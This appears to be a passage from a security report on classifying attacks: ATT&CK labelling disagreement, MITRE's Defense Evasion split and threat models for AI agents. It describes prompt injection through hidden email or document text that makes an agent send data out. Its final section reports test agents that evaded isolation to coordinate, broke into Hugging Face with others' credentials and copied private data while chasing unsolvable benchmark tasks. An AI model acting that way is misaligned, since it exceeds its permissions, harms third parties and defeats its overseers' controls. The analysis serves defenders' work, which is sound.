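When an incident fitted several labels, OWASP's incident counts depended on which one somebody chose. Such counts are comparable only if different people would choose the same labels. Researchers can test this by having several people label the same items and comparing their answers.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two analysts might label the same 100 actions as either Collection or Exfiltration and agree on 80 of them, but they would agree on some even if both were guessing. If each used each label half the time, both would guess Collection in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 per cent of cases and Exfiltration in another 25 per cent, so they would agree on 50 per cent by chance.

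Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance, then:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ) = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.6

The analysts achieved 60 per cent of the possible improvement over chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The same 80 agreements can give very different kappas, depending on how many labels there are and how often the analysts use each one.

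| Labels | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa for 80 agreements in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Two, each used half the time | 50% | 0.60 |
| Two, one of them used 90% of the time | 82% | −0.11 |
| Fifteen, all used equally | 6.7% | 0.79 |

ATT&CK has 15 tactics and more than 200 techniques, so 80 per cent agreement on tactics is usually less impressive than 80 per cent agreement on techniques. A single score for both levels hides this difference.

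Basic kappa also assumes that each analyst gives each item one label, whereas ATT&CK allows several. Researchers can measure overlap instead. If one analyst records Collection and Exfiltration and the other records only Exfiltration, they share one of the two labels. Overlap is easy to understand but doesn't correct for chance agreement. Neither measure shows whether the labels are right, because two analysts who learned the same mistake can agree and both be wrong.

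### Three products and 37 threats

In *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?*, Virkud, Inam and colleagues (2024) compared the ATT&CK labels in three commercial products that watch computers for signs of intrusion. The products search activity logs using rules, and the vendors' analysts tag most of these rules with ATT&CK techniques. The study used 867 rules from Carbon Black, 911 from Splunk and 473 from Elastic, all from October 2022.

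To find rules aimed at the same threat, Virkud and colleagues searched the rules' descriptions for the names of malicious programs, hacking groups and known software flaws. They found 191 threats, 37 of which appeared in the rules of at least two products.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Threats for which no two products had a technique in common | 19 of 37 |
| Threats for which the products' techniques matched completely | 1 of 37 |
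| Technique labels on which the products agreed | 37 of 296 (12.5%) |
| The same, for the nine threats in all three products | 4 of 141 (2.8%) |

These figures measure overlap, so they aren't comparable with a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. Labels chosen at random would seldom match, because ATT&CK had 191 techniques at the time, but some matches would still occur by chance because the products favoured similar techniques. Carbon Black, for instance, had given 142 of its rules the same technique label.

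The figures also overstate the disagreement. The hacking group FIN7 uses many methods, and the three products linked it to 14 techniques with none in common. If one product detects how the group enters a network and another detects how it steals data, their labels should differ. Virkud and colleagues acknowledge this problem, so they also examined rules that detect nearly the same behaviour.

| Behaviour | Carbon Black | Elastic | Splunk |
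|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting a flaw in pkexec, a program that grants higher permissions | Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation; Hijack Execution Flow | Exploitation for Privilege Escalation |
| Taking over another user's permissions through a named pipe, a channel between programs | Access Token Manipulation | Access Token Manipulation | Command and Scripting Interpreter; Create or Modify System Process |
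| Running nslookup, a tool for looking up Internet addresses, with certain options | Not compared | Application Layer Protocol | Exfiltration Over Alternative Protocol |

In the pkexec case, all three vendors could defend their choices, because an attacker who exploits the flaw also abuses a mechanism for raising permissions. MITRE's descriptions of the two techniques are hard to tell apart.

The named pipe case shows why tactics and techniques need separate scores. A single command would trigger all three rules, yet Elastic and Splunk list no technique in common. They do share one tactic, Privilege Escalation. Elastic also lists Defense Evasion, while Splunk also lists Execution and Persistence. Splunk's techniques describe the use of the command line and a system process, while Elastic's describes what the attacker gains.

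With nslookup, the vendors disagree about the goal as well. Their rules differ by one search term, but Elastic's label is under Command and Control and Splunk's under Exfiltration. Attackers can use address lookups both to send commands to a computer and to get data out of it. Virkud and colleagues warn that an analyst could attribute the same activity to quite different goals, depending on which product the company bought.

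Labels can differ even within one product. Carbon Black had two rules for the malicious program NotPetya, and any event that triggered the narrower rule would also trigger the broader one. Only the broader rule had the label OS Credential Dumping, which refers to stealing passwords, so the same event could produce one alert with that label and one without it.

These cases are better evidence of real disagreement than the overall percentages, but Virkud and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so the cases don't show how often vendors label identical behaviour differently.

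### What the disagreement does to counts

The inconsistency matters most when companies treat the number of techniques a product covers as a measure of its quality. Virkud and colleagues found 19 security vendors that had used ATT&CK in their advertising. A firm that assesses cyber risk told the researchers its customers took 90 per cent coverage to mean "90% secure".

The three products covered between 48 and 55 per cent of the techniques. When Virkud and colleagues counted only rules the vendors rated high risk, coverage fell to 25 per cent for Splunk and 26 per cent for Elastic. Carbon Black had no comparable risk scores.

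The nslookup rules show how inconsistent labels distort such charts. Elastic gets credit for one technique and Splunk for another, although their rules catch almost the same events. A company that owned one product and bought the other to fill the apparent gap would gain very little from the second product's rule.

When Virkud and colleagues discussed their results with MITRE, one staff member suggested that inconsistent labels might not be a problem and could even be good. That is reasonable when an experienced analyst can read the command behind each label, but less reassuring when a manager sees only a table of labels.

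Keeping the details would reduce the problem. In a talk listed in the programme for MITRE's annual conference, *ATT&CKcon 6.0* (2025), Billy Purnell of Lloyds Banking Group called for a standard format for recording procedures. If both vendors' records included the full nslookup command, a company could recognise the two alerts as the same event even if their labels differed.

All these rules were for ordinary computers, so the percentages don't apply to AI incidents. But analysts using ATLAS face similar choices, such as whether someone copied a model to practise on it or to keep it. Measuring how often they agree would require at least two independent labels for each incident.

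### Actions that don't reveal intent

Clearer definitions wouldn't settle every case, because a log records what somebody did but not why. An administrator may run the same nslookup command as an intruder, as with the network command ipconfig. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, which does research with security companies and large users of ATT&CK, began a project called Ambiguous Techniques on this problem.

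The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Overview* defines an ambiguous technique as one whose observable traces aren't enough to establish malicious intent "with a preponderance of certainty". Many of these techniques involve "living off the land", or using programs already on the victim's computer.

"Intent" here means only whether an action is malicious or benign, not which tactic it serves. A defender may be sure that an intruder ran nslookup and still not know whether the intruder was sending commands or stealing data.

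The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Determine Malice Through Context* (2025) describes three kinds of context that can help determine whether an action is malicious: peripheral, chain-level and technique-level. If somebody compresses a folder of customer records, peripheral context might include whether their job involves such records. Chain-level context is what happened before, during and after the compression. Technique-level context might include whether the person chose an unusual program or protected the archive with a password.

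The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Context to Determine Intent* developed its method for chain-level context by studying well-known breaches. For the technique Archive Collected Data, the researchers mapped what attackers did around the time they archived data and found that exfiltration often came immediately afterwards. Most of the resulting detection rules look for two techniques in sequence.

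A pattern that is common in attacks may still be weak evidence of an attack. Suppose a company's computers create 10,000 archives a month, of which intruders create 10. Intruders send out 8 of their 10, while staff send out only 1 per cent of theirs, or about 100. The rule "archive, then send" will produce about 108 alerts, of which only 8 will concern intruders. The added context raises the intruders' share from 0.1 per cent to 7 per cent, but most alerts are still false. Studying breaches alone can't reveal this, because it doesn't show how often the company's own staff do the same thing.

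The project's second stage, the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Ambiguous Techniques Extension* (2026), sets out the minimum data needed to detect a technique and introduces scores for how much confidence a detection deserves. Seven organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Citigroup, tested the scoring. All seven were partners in the project, so the evaluation was not independent.

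The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *2025 Impact Report* includes a plan to apply the method to insiders in 2026. That will be a harder test, because a dishonest employee may be authorised to open the files. According to the ATT&CKcon programme, an automated system at the software company GitLab sends 40 per cent of its security alerts to the employees concerned so that they can confirm or deny the activity. This can clear up many innocent cases, but a dishonest employee can lie, and an intruder who controls an employee's account may answer instead.

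### Why MITRE retired Defense Evasion

MITRE announced its plans for Defense Evasion in October 2025, in a conference talk by Cat Self, who leads its ATT&CK work on macOS and Linux. *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic*, the security vendor D3 Security's notes on the talk, gives several reasons for the change. Defense Evasion contained more than 45 techniques and had become a "dumping ground". It also didn't describe a true goal, because attackers try to evade defences throughout an operation.

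The last reason is weaker than it sounds, because attackers also run code and explore the network at many stages, yet MITRE kept Execution and Discovery. MITRE's design document defines tactics as short-term goals, so a tactic needn't be the attacker's final objective. Attackers who evade defences throughout an operation presumably also try to stay hidden throughout it, so the same objection would apply to the replacement tactic that covers staying hidden.

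A better argument for the change is that Defense Evasion covered two situations that call for different responses. An intruder might give a malicious program an innocent name, or switch off the software that would have detected it. On 28 April 2026, MITRE gave each situation its own tactic in version 19 of ATT&CK. The split applies only to the matrix for enterprise networks, and ATLAS still had its own Defense Evasion tactic in July.

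| | Stealth | Defense Impairment |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | TA0005, formerly Defense Evasion | TA0112, new |
| What the attacker is trying to do | Hide by making their actions look normal | Break security tools so that defenders can't see or trust what is happening |
| State of the defences | Working, but deceived | Damaged, altered or switched off |
| Example | Masquerading | Disable or Modify Tools |

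D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026) explains the practical difference. Defenders who suspect Stealth need to search for related events and work out whether the activity is malicious. If an attacker has impaired a defence, defenders need to contain the attack at once and check that the affected tool still works. They may also have to notice that a tool has stopped reporting, which is difficult for teams used to waiting for alerts.

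### A method becomes a goal

Before the split, MITRE classified *Impair Defenses* (T1562) as a technique under Defense Evasion, so impairing defences was a way to achieve the goal of evading them. Impairing defences is now a goal itself, and many of the old sub-techniques are ways to achieve it. Self's talk used the name "Impair Defenses" for the planned tactic.

MITRE merged T1562 and two of its sub-techniques, Disable or Modify Tools and Indicator Blocking, into a new technique, T1685, also called Disable or Modify Tools. It withdrew the other sub-techniques and reissued them under Defense Impairment with new numbers. Most other techniques kept their numbers and only changed tactic, and a few moved to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation.

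The promotion of a technique to a tactic fits the earlier observation that almost every goal in an attack is also a means to another goal. An intruder switches off a logging tool to avoid detection, and avoids detection to keep stealing data. MITRE now classes disabling defences as a goal rather than a method because that is more useful to defenders.

### Intent or means?

D3 Security and Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026) both describe the split as one of attacker intent. MITRE's definitions are less clear about this. Its *Stealth* requires the attacker to hide "without modifying security controls or compromising collection and monitoring feeds", which restricts the method. An intruder who alters a monitoring tool to hide has the same purpose as one who disguises a file, but falls under the other tactic.

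For example, one of Carbon Black's rules in 2022 looked for a Windows command that erases event logs. The rule was labelled Indicator Removal, under Defense Evasion. MITRE now lists Clear Windows Event Logs as a form of Disable or Modify Tools, under Defense Impairment, but says in the description that attackers do it "to hide the activity of an intrusion". Someone who read only that description would probably choose Stealth.

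Other entries under Defense Impairment damage a security mechanism, but not necessarily for the purpose in the tactic's definition, which is to stop defenders from seeing or trusting what is happening. In Modify Authentication Process, attackers change how a system checks logins so they can collect passwords or get into accounts. They use Weaken Encryption to read protected data.

Modify Registry, which covers changes to the Windows settings database, is even more awkward. MITRE had considered deleting it. According to D3 Security's notes, MITRE examined all 269 recorded examples and found that changing the registry was almost always a way to carry out some other technique. MITRE nevertheless kept the entry in version 19, under Defense Impairment, and still described it as something attackers use to aid "defense evasion, persistence, and execution", even though it had just retired Defense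 Evasion as a goal.

Some entries under Stealth are questionable too. MITRE put a new technique, Social Engineering, there, with Impersonation and Email Spoofing as sub-techniques. D3 Security says defenders should look for results such as a password reset or an approved payment. An attacker who persuades a help desk to reset a password usually wants access, even if impersonating an employee also hides their identity.

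MITRE allows for some of this by listing certain techniques under both tactics. This is more accurate than forcing each technique into one category, but analysts will still have to choose between the tactics for individual events. For techniques that exploit software flaws, MITRE kept its 2018 practice of one entry per goal. It renamed Exploitation for Defense Evasion as Exploitation for Stealth and added Exploitation for Defense Impairment. An analyst must now know whether the attacker wanted to hide or to impair defences before choosing the technique.

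A boundary based partly on means could still improve agreement, because investigators can often establish whether somebody changed a security tool even when they can't tell why. Two analysts who both find a deleted log may agree on Defense Impairment more readily than on a distinction based only on the attacker's intent. A proper test would have several analysts label the same events under both versions, then compare the kappas separately for tactics and techniques. A higher kappa for tactics under the new version would show that the new boundary was easier to apply, but not that it described attackers' goals better.

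### The cost of relabelling

"No adversary changed their behavior on April 28," as D3 Security puts it, but anyone with rules, charts or reports based on Defense Evasion had to update them. MITRE published a conversion table, which is enough for most renumbered techniques. But somebody has to read each old rule for Exploitation for Defense Evasion, because the table doesn't show whether the rule was meant to detect hiding from defenses or breaking them.

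Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19* explains that Elastic updates its own rules automatically, but customers must update any rules they wrote themselves. Elastic advises them to replace references to T1562 first, then decide for each remaining Defense Evasion rule whether the behaviour is meant to avoid detection or disable a control. Some rules may belong under other tactics. Rules that still use a retired tactic or technique don't appear on the product's coverage chart, so a company's coverage can seem to fall even though every rule is still running.

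Reusing the identifier TA0005 creates a less visible problem, because a search for it in Elastic can return old alerts for Defense Evasion together with new ones for Stealth. Each alert keeps the label its rule had when the alert was created, and updating the rule affects only new alerts.

Suppose a company had 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month, 60 for hiding and 40 for damaged defences. After it updates its rules, a chart that counts alerts under TA0005 will show 60. Attacks will appear to have fallen by 40 per cent, although only the labels have changed. Adding the alerts under TA0112 restores the total, as long as no rules have moved to other tactics.

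The company can't just draw a line on the chart at 28 April either, because the meaning of TA0005 changes for each rule on the day somebody updates it. For weeks or months, the same identifier may have both meanings. If MITRE had given Stealth a new identifier, it would have avoided this confusion, but every search for TA0005 would have stopped finding new alerts once the company had updated its rules.

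### How constant are the tactics?

MITRE's design document predicted that tactics would change little. ATT&CK had 12 tactics in July 2020, 14 in the version that Virkud and colleagues studied, and 15 in version 19.

| Version | Tactics | Techniques |
|---|---|---|
| 11, used by Virkud and colleagues | 14 | 191 |
| 19, April 2026 | 15 | 222 |
| 20, October 2026 | 15 | 227 |

The number of tactics has been steadier than the number of techniques, which grew by 19 per cent, but it understates how much the tactics changed. Defense Evasion was the largest tactic in version 11, with about 42 techniques, more than a fifth of the catalogue, so splitting it affected far more records than adding a small tactic would have.

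The labels changed although attackers' behaviour hadn't, just as when MITRE added Collection in 2016. Brian Donohue of the security firm Red Canary argued in an ATT&CKcon talk that attackers have largely used the same small set of techniques for years. If he is right, ATT&CK's tactics have changed mostly because its editors were looking for more useful categories.

The October release kept the new division. MITRE's notes on version 20 list 15 tactics for enterprise networks, as in April, and mention no changes to them. The release did add techniques, which include prompt injection and the theft of data through AI agents, according to the Japanese trade article *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). MITRE placed both under goals it had originally defined for human intruders in ordinary networks.

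## Writing a threat model that keeps goals and methods apart, 2025 to 2026

A company that models threats to its own AI system can take attack methods from catalogues such as ATT&CK and ATLAS and arrange them under goals and harms it chooses itself. Carmakers already do something similar, because the cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 requires them to identify what needs protection separately from the ways to attack it.

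Stappen, Turan and colleagues (2026), in *Agent2Agent Threats in Safety-Critical LLM Assistants*, apply this rule to voice assistants in cars. They object that OWASP's guide to agent threats mixes methods with consequences, and count seven of its ten categories as methods, two as consequences and one as a mixture. An engineer who looks up "memory poisoning" learns what the attacker tampers with, but not how this could harm the driver. A poisoned memory could make the assistant reveal the driver's location, announce a false engine failure or recommend unsafe routes. Stappen and colleagues therefore list the ways to attack each thing worth protecting, as well as everything that each method of attack could damage.

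### From the harm back to the method

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) sets out a fuller procedure. The analyst first maps the system's parts, the data that pass between them and the boundaries where trust changes. The system's owner then rates how badly the business would be damaged if each asset lost its confidentiality, integrity or availability. Each serious harm becomes the root of an attack tree, a diagram that breaks an outcome down into what has to happen first.

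| Level of the tree | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Impact scenario | A harm to a particular asset | Customers' records leave the database |
| Attack objective | A goal the attacker must reach for the harm to occur | Getting the data out |
| Attack technique | A method of reaching that goal | Making the agent send the data with one of its tools |
| Attack vector | The technique at a particular point in this system | The agent's email function |

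The attacker has to achieve every objective, but one working vector is enough for each. Analysts rate a vector as low, moderate or high by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill it demands, and by judging how well existing controls would stop it. If ℓ(*o*, *v*) is the rating of vector *v* for objective *o*, the likelihood of the whole scenario is:

*L* = min over *o* of ( max over *v* of ℓ(*o*, *v*) )

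The maximum reflects an attacker who takes the easiest route to each objective, and the minimum reflects the hardest objective. Analysts then multiply the likelihood grade by the impact grade, counting low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, to get a score from 1 to 9.

Threats with the same score can need different repairs. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) also builds attack trees, but scores them with CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities. Three threats under one attacker goal each scored 7.5: taking over a user's session, taking over the model's session, and extracting the model. Better session management would do little against model extraction, so the defender needs to know the method as well as the score.

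### The booking business

Van hamme and colleagues tried their method on OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that can run commands, browse the web, send messages and remember earlier conversations. They modelled a developer who runs a small online booking business alone and instructs the agent through the messaging app Telegram. The agent answers customers' emails and can query the live database of bookings and payments. They identified nine impact scenarios, eight of them with high impact.

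In the most detailed scenario, a dishonest customer wants other customers' personal data. The customer sends a support email with hidden instructions in an attachment. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the instructions and the data then leave the system. One possible control is a sandbox, a closed environment where the agent's commands run without network access.

| Objective | Technique | Vector | With the sandbox |
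|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulate the model | Indirect prompt injection | Hidden text in a support email | Unaffected |
| Get the data out | Use of a tool | A command that uploads the data | Blocked |
| Get the data out | Use of a tool | An email from the agent | Unaffected |
| Get the data out | Data hidden in a web address | An image that Telegram loads automatically | Unaffected |
| Get the data out | Data hidden in a web address | A link that somebody has to click | Unaffected, but less likely to succeed |

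The scenario scores 9 with or without the sandbox, because the sandbox stops the upload command but the agent's messaging tool runs outside it. Van hamme and colleagues bring the score down to 3 with a list of approved email recipients and a filter that removes or rewrites suspicious web addresses in the agent's replies. Neither control makes the model less likely to follow the hidden instructions. The model remains highly likely to follow them because the agent is supposed to read customers' emails.

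The result partly reflects the scoring rule, which takes the maximum, so closing one of several easy routes doesn't change the score until the last one is closed. Van hamme and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at how many routes remain open. The scores are expert judgements about a modelled system, not results of attacks on a running one, and they leave out any route the analyst hasn't thought of.

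### Objectives that nobody has

Another scenario has no attacker. The developer asks the agent to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The agent writes a valid database command but leaves out the condition "unpaid", so it also cancels paid bookings. Customers get false cancellation notices and the payment system tries to issue refunds.

Van hamme and colleagues use the same tree for this accident, with "unexpected LLM behaviour" as an objective where an attack would have "LLM behavioural manipulation". The tree's logic is sound, because the model must make the mistake and the system must let it act on the mistake. But unexpected behaviour is a failure mode that nobody has as an objective, so a company that counted the objectives in its trees would count accidents as attackers' goals. Calling this level "necessary conditions" would avoid the problem.

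Manipulating the model also differs from stealing data as a goal, because the attacker wants it only for what it makes possible. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, groups attackers' goals into "enablers", which give the attacker more power, and "outcomes", which do the damage. An analyst could label the objectives in an attack tree the same way.

The booking accident scores 6, which falls to 3 if the agent can only read the database. However, read-only access also prevents the agent from doing what the developer asked. Van hamme and colleagues suggest instead that a person confirm each change before it takes effect, so the agent can still do the task.

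The score of 6 is arguably too high. The case study rates the impact of malicious corruption of the database as high and that of accidental corruption as only moderate. However, each scenario takes the highest rating from any source, so the accident gets the impact rating for an attack. With its own rating it would score 4, or 2 with the read-only control. The case study also rates accidental disclosure of the database as not applicable, although an agent that answers customers' emails could send one customer another's records by mistake, much as the email assistant did with the honest supplier. The method can represent such a case, but only if the analyst rates accidents separately from attacks and doesn't assume that a leak requires an attacker.

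### When a tactic needs its techniques

Murray, Quarks and colleagues wanted probabilities instead of grades, so in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) they built nine models of cyberattacks to estimate how much AI adds to the expected damage. They follow a general method from *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), which traces how a hazard leads to harm and then assigns numbers to the steps.

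Murray and colleagues rejected attack trees because each tree describes one network. They were modelling whole classes of victims, such as small businesses, and had little data at the level of individual networks. Instead, they used ATT&CK's tactics as the steps in their models, keeping a tactic only if its failure would stop the attack.

The threat model for ransomware against small businesses uses 11 of the 14 tactics that ATT&CK had at the time. It omits Persistence because a fast attacker may not need it. It omits Defense Evasion because an attacker who runs malicious code successfully has already evaded the defences, and the estimate for Execution includes this. It also omits Credential Access, partly because that tactic overlaps with Privilege Escalation.

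Four considerations then determine whether to break a tactic into techniques.

| Consideration | When to break the tactic up | In the ransomware model |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of AI | AI would help with some techniques more than others | Impact: AI may help to negotiate a ransom but hardly to encrypt files |
| Core techniques | The scenario depends on particular techniques | Initial Access stays whole because the scenario has only one way in |
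| Quality of estimates | Experts know enough about how attackers proceed | Discovery stays whole because attackers could use many techniques |
| Bottlenecks | The tactic could plausibly fail | Reconnaissance stays whole because it almost always succeeds |

They broke up only one tactic, Impact. More detail wouldn't necessarily have improved the model, because each technique needs its own estimate, and a detailed model can look precise even when its estimates are guesses. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, some of whom doubted that the available data justify more complex models.

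Murray and colleagues also moved a technique when its ATT&CK tactic didn't match its purpose in the attack. In the ransomware model, they put OS Credential Dumping under Privilege Escalation instead of Credential Access because the stolen passwords give the attacker higher permissions. The model lists it there as an alternative to exploiting a software flaw.

### AND, OR and CHOICE

A tactic with several techniques needs a rule for combining them.

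| Rule | Meaning | Probability, if *A* and *B* are independent |
|---|---|---|
| AND | The attacker needs both techniques | P(*A*) × P(*B*) |
| OR | Either is enough, and the attacker can try both | P(*A*) + P(*B*) − P(*A*) × P(*B*) |
| CHOICE | Either is enough, but the attacker can try only one | The probability of the technique chosen |

Suppose an attacker can reach a company's price list in two ways. The email assistant obeys a hidden instruction with probability 0.3, and a phishing email produces a working login with probability 0.2. After either success, the attacker gets the list out with probability 0.5. These numbers are invented, and the two access techniques are independent.

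If the attacker can try both techniques, the chance of getting in is 0.3 + 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.44, and the chance of stealing the list is 0.44 × 0.5 = 0.22. If the attacker can try only one and picks the better one, the chance of stealing the list is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. If the attacker picks one by tossing a coin, it is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. The analyst therefore needs to know both what the attacker can try and how well each technique works.

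The overall probability also depends on whether the attempts are independent. One mail filter might stop both emails, so the attempts would tend to fail together. The chance that at least one email gets the attacker in is between 0.3 and 0.5, depending on how much the successes overlap, and the chance of theft is between 0.15 and 0.25. Jackson and colleagues consider independence "rarely justified" for AI-assisted attacks, because a model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it. Modelling the dependencies takes a lot of work, since five estimates form 10 pairs and ten form 45.

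Murray and colleagues deal with part of this problem by asking experts how likely each step is once the previous one has succeeded. For the small-business ransomware model without AI, they multiply nine such estimates:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

The attack succeeds about 6.4 per cent of the time. The estimates are very uncertain, with the one for Initial Access, for example, ranging from 25 to 90 per cent. The product also treats each step as a complete success or a complete failure. An attacker who encrypts a company's files but fails to steal any data counts as unsuccessful, although the company still has to restore its systems. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

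### One event counted twice

The calculated probability is too low if two steps are the same event under different names. Suppose the company's analyst lists "prompt injection succeeds" with probability 0.3, "the assistant obeys the attacker" with 0.3, and "the data is removed" with 0.5. The first two entries describe one event, so the correct result is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Multiplying all three gives 0.045, and the company would expect 45 thefts in 1,000 attempts instead of 150.

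Asking for conditional probabilities exposes the mistake. Once the injection has succeeded, the assistant has already obeyed, so the second probability should be 1. The calculation is then 0.3 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.15.

Duplicates can also make an attack look more likely than it is. If the analyst lists the same event as two alternative ways in, joined with OR, the chance of access becomes 0.3 + 0.3 − 0.09 = 0.51, and the chance of theft rises to 0.255. Existing lists make this mistake easy. *MCP-38* (2026) classifies threats to systems that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to tools. One of its threats is the "rug pull", in which a tool changes its behaviour after users have come to trust it. This threat fits several OWASP categories, so a company that treated those categories as separate routes would count one tool several times.

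Exact duplicates don't affect MATRA's rule, because repeating a rating changes neither a minimum nor a maximum. But the rule gives a cruder answer. It would give 0.3 for the theft under the invented probabilities, with or without the duplicate. That is twice the correct figure for an attacker who tries only the hidden instruction, because the minimum ignores the chance of failing at the easier step.

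Murray and colleagues avoided a less obvious case of double counting. About 30 per cent of victims pay the ransom, and the estimate of damage already reflects this by reducing a typical payment of $550,000 to an average of $165,000 per successful attack. Treating payment as a final step in the attack, and so including the 30 per cent in the probability of success as well, would have cut the expected ransom by another 70 per cent.

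### A procedure for separating the levels

The following procedure is this report's own and draws on these methods and on the problems in the catalogues. Nobody has tested whether it makes analysts agree more often.

1. Name the goal of each step without naming a method. "Get the price list out of the company" is a goal, while "leak the list by prompt injection" already includes a method.
2. Name the method without assuming that it works. "Put an instruction for the assistant in an email" describes an attempt, and a separate field records whether it succeeded.
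3. Look for another method that could serve the goal and another goal that the method could serve. If there is no other method, the goal may be a method under another name. If there is no other goal, the method's name may include its result.
4. Record the failure mechanism and the effect in separate fields.
5. Allow a technique to have several tactics. In the record of an incident, include only the tactics for which there is evidence.
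6. Write "unknown" where the evidence doesn't show what somebody intended. Write "none" only where it shows that nobody attacked.
7. Before calculating a probability, ask how likely each step is once the earlier ones have succeeded. A step that is then certain may be a duplicate.

The third step adapts the two-way check by Stappen and colleagues. The fifth is included because attacks often have more than one purpose. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found 79 papers on threats to agents that stated the attacker's objective. About 66 per cent included making the agent act without authorisation, and 47 per cent included stealing data. The percentages for the five most common objectives add up to about 214, so the papers had more than two objectives each on average. Some of the overlap occurs because one objective is a means to another. For example, an agent that emails out a stolen file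 is also acting without authorisation.

A threat model that puts several labels in one field doesn't show which step came first. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) describes each threat by the parts of the system affected, the trust boundaries involved, the security properties violated and the designs that researchers have tested. It allows several labels for each threat but deliberately leaves out order and cause. That suits a survey of the literature, but a company investigating a theft should number the steps and record a goal and a method for each.

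### The email assistant's record

Suppose the company discovers the next morning that its price list was stolen. It has the stranger's email, with the instruction in white letters, and a log showing that the assistant sent the list to an outside address. An analyst drafts the record and then corrects it.

| Field | First draft | Problem | Corrected entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motive | Money | Nothing in the evidence shows this | Unknown |
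| Tactic | Steal the prices by prompt injection | Includes the method | Get the price list out of the company |
| Technique | Hijack the assistant | Assumes success | Put a hidden instruction for the assistant in an email |
| Succeeded? | No such field | The name of the technique implied the answer | Yes, according to the log |
| Failure mechanism | Data leak | Describes the effect | The model treated the email's text as an instruction, and the mail tool could send any file to anyone |
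| Effect | A rival knows the prices | Nobody has identified the recipient | The list reached an outside address |

The corrected tactic and technique pass the two-way check, because an attacker could pursue the same goal through phishing and could also use a hidden instruction for another goal, such as falsifying a summary. The instruction to send the list outside is good evidence for the tactic. If the instruction had been only to search for the list, the analyst could record the search but would have to leave the attacker's next goal as "unknown".

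For the supplier's request, "please send us the current price list", the motive, tactic and technique should all be entered as "unknown" until somebody has checked it, because an attacker could send the same sentence. If the company confirms that a real supplier wrote it in good faith, all three become "none". The company can restrict the mail tool without waiting for that check.

### A case the procedure leaves undecided

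Some attacks work only if the attacker also gets a user to act. Suppose the attacker puts the hidden instruction in a shared document, which the assistant will read only if an employee asks about it. The attacker then sends the employee a harmless-looking email: "Could you check the delivery dates in the shared document?" The employee asks the assistant, which opens the document and reads the instruction.

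Stappen and colleagues call the route that malicious text takes to its victim a "poison path" and the actions that make the victim read it a "trigger path". In EchoLeak, the trigger was any ordinary question that led Copilot to retrieve the malicious email, so the attacker could wait for one. In the attack discussed here, the attacker has to cause the trigger, which Stappen and colleagues call an "attack within an attack".

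Getting the assistant to open the document passes the check as a tactic, because the attacker could also achieve it by telephoning the employee or sending a calendar invitation. It also passes as a technique, because opening the document could lead to a stolen price list or a false invoice. One analyst could therefore record two steps, with the harmless-looking email as the technique in the first, while another could record one step and describe the email as part of the procedure. Both would have followed the rules, but their counts of tactics would differ.

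A company could record a separate step whenever a defender has a separate chance to stop the attack. The employee might have been suspicious of the email, so the company would then record two steps. But that number would depend on what the defender can do, as does MITRE's decision about whether a behaviour deserves its own entry. The attacker's intentions would be the same whether the company recorded one step or two.

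## Attacks by AI agents that nobody ordered, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No human had told them to. They took the same kinds of steps as a human intruder, so ATT&CK's tactics seem to apply. But a tactic is supposed to be an adversary's goal, and it isn't obvious whose goal this was.

### What the agents did

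The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. KQED observes that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to break into another company's servers.

Some of the tasks were impossible. The benchmark's creators estimate that nobody could exploit 30 to 40 per cent of the programs through the intended flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks in its version had never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass.

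For its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had been exchanging messages on an improvised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and about 5 per cent ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no model had solved.

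Between 10 and 13 July, the agents used other people's login credentials, ran their own commands on Hugging Face's production servers and copied private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### What they were looking for

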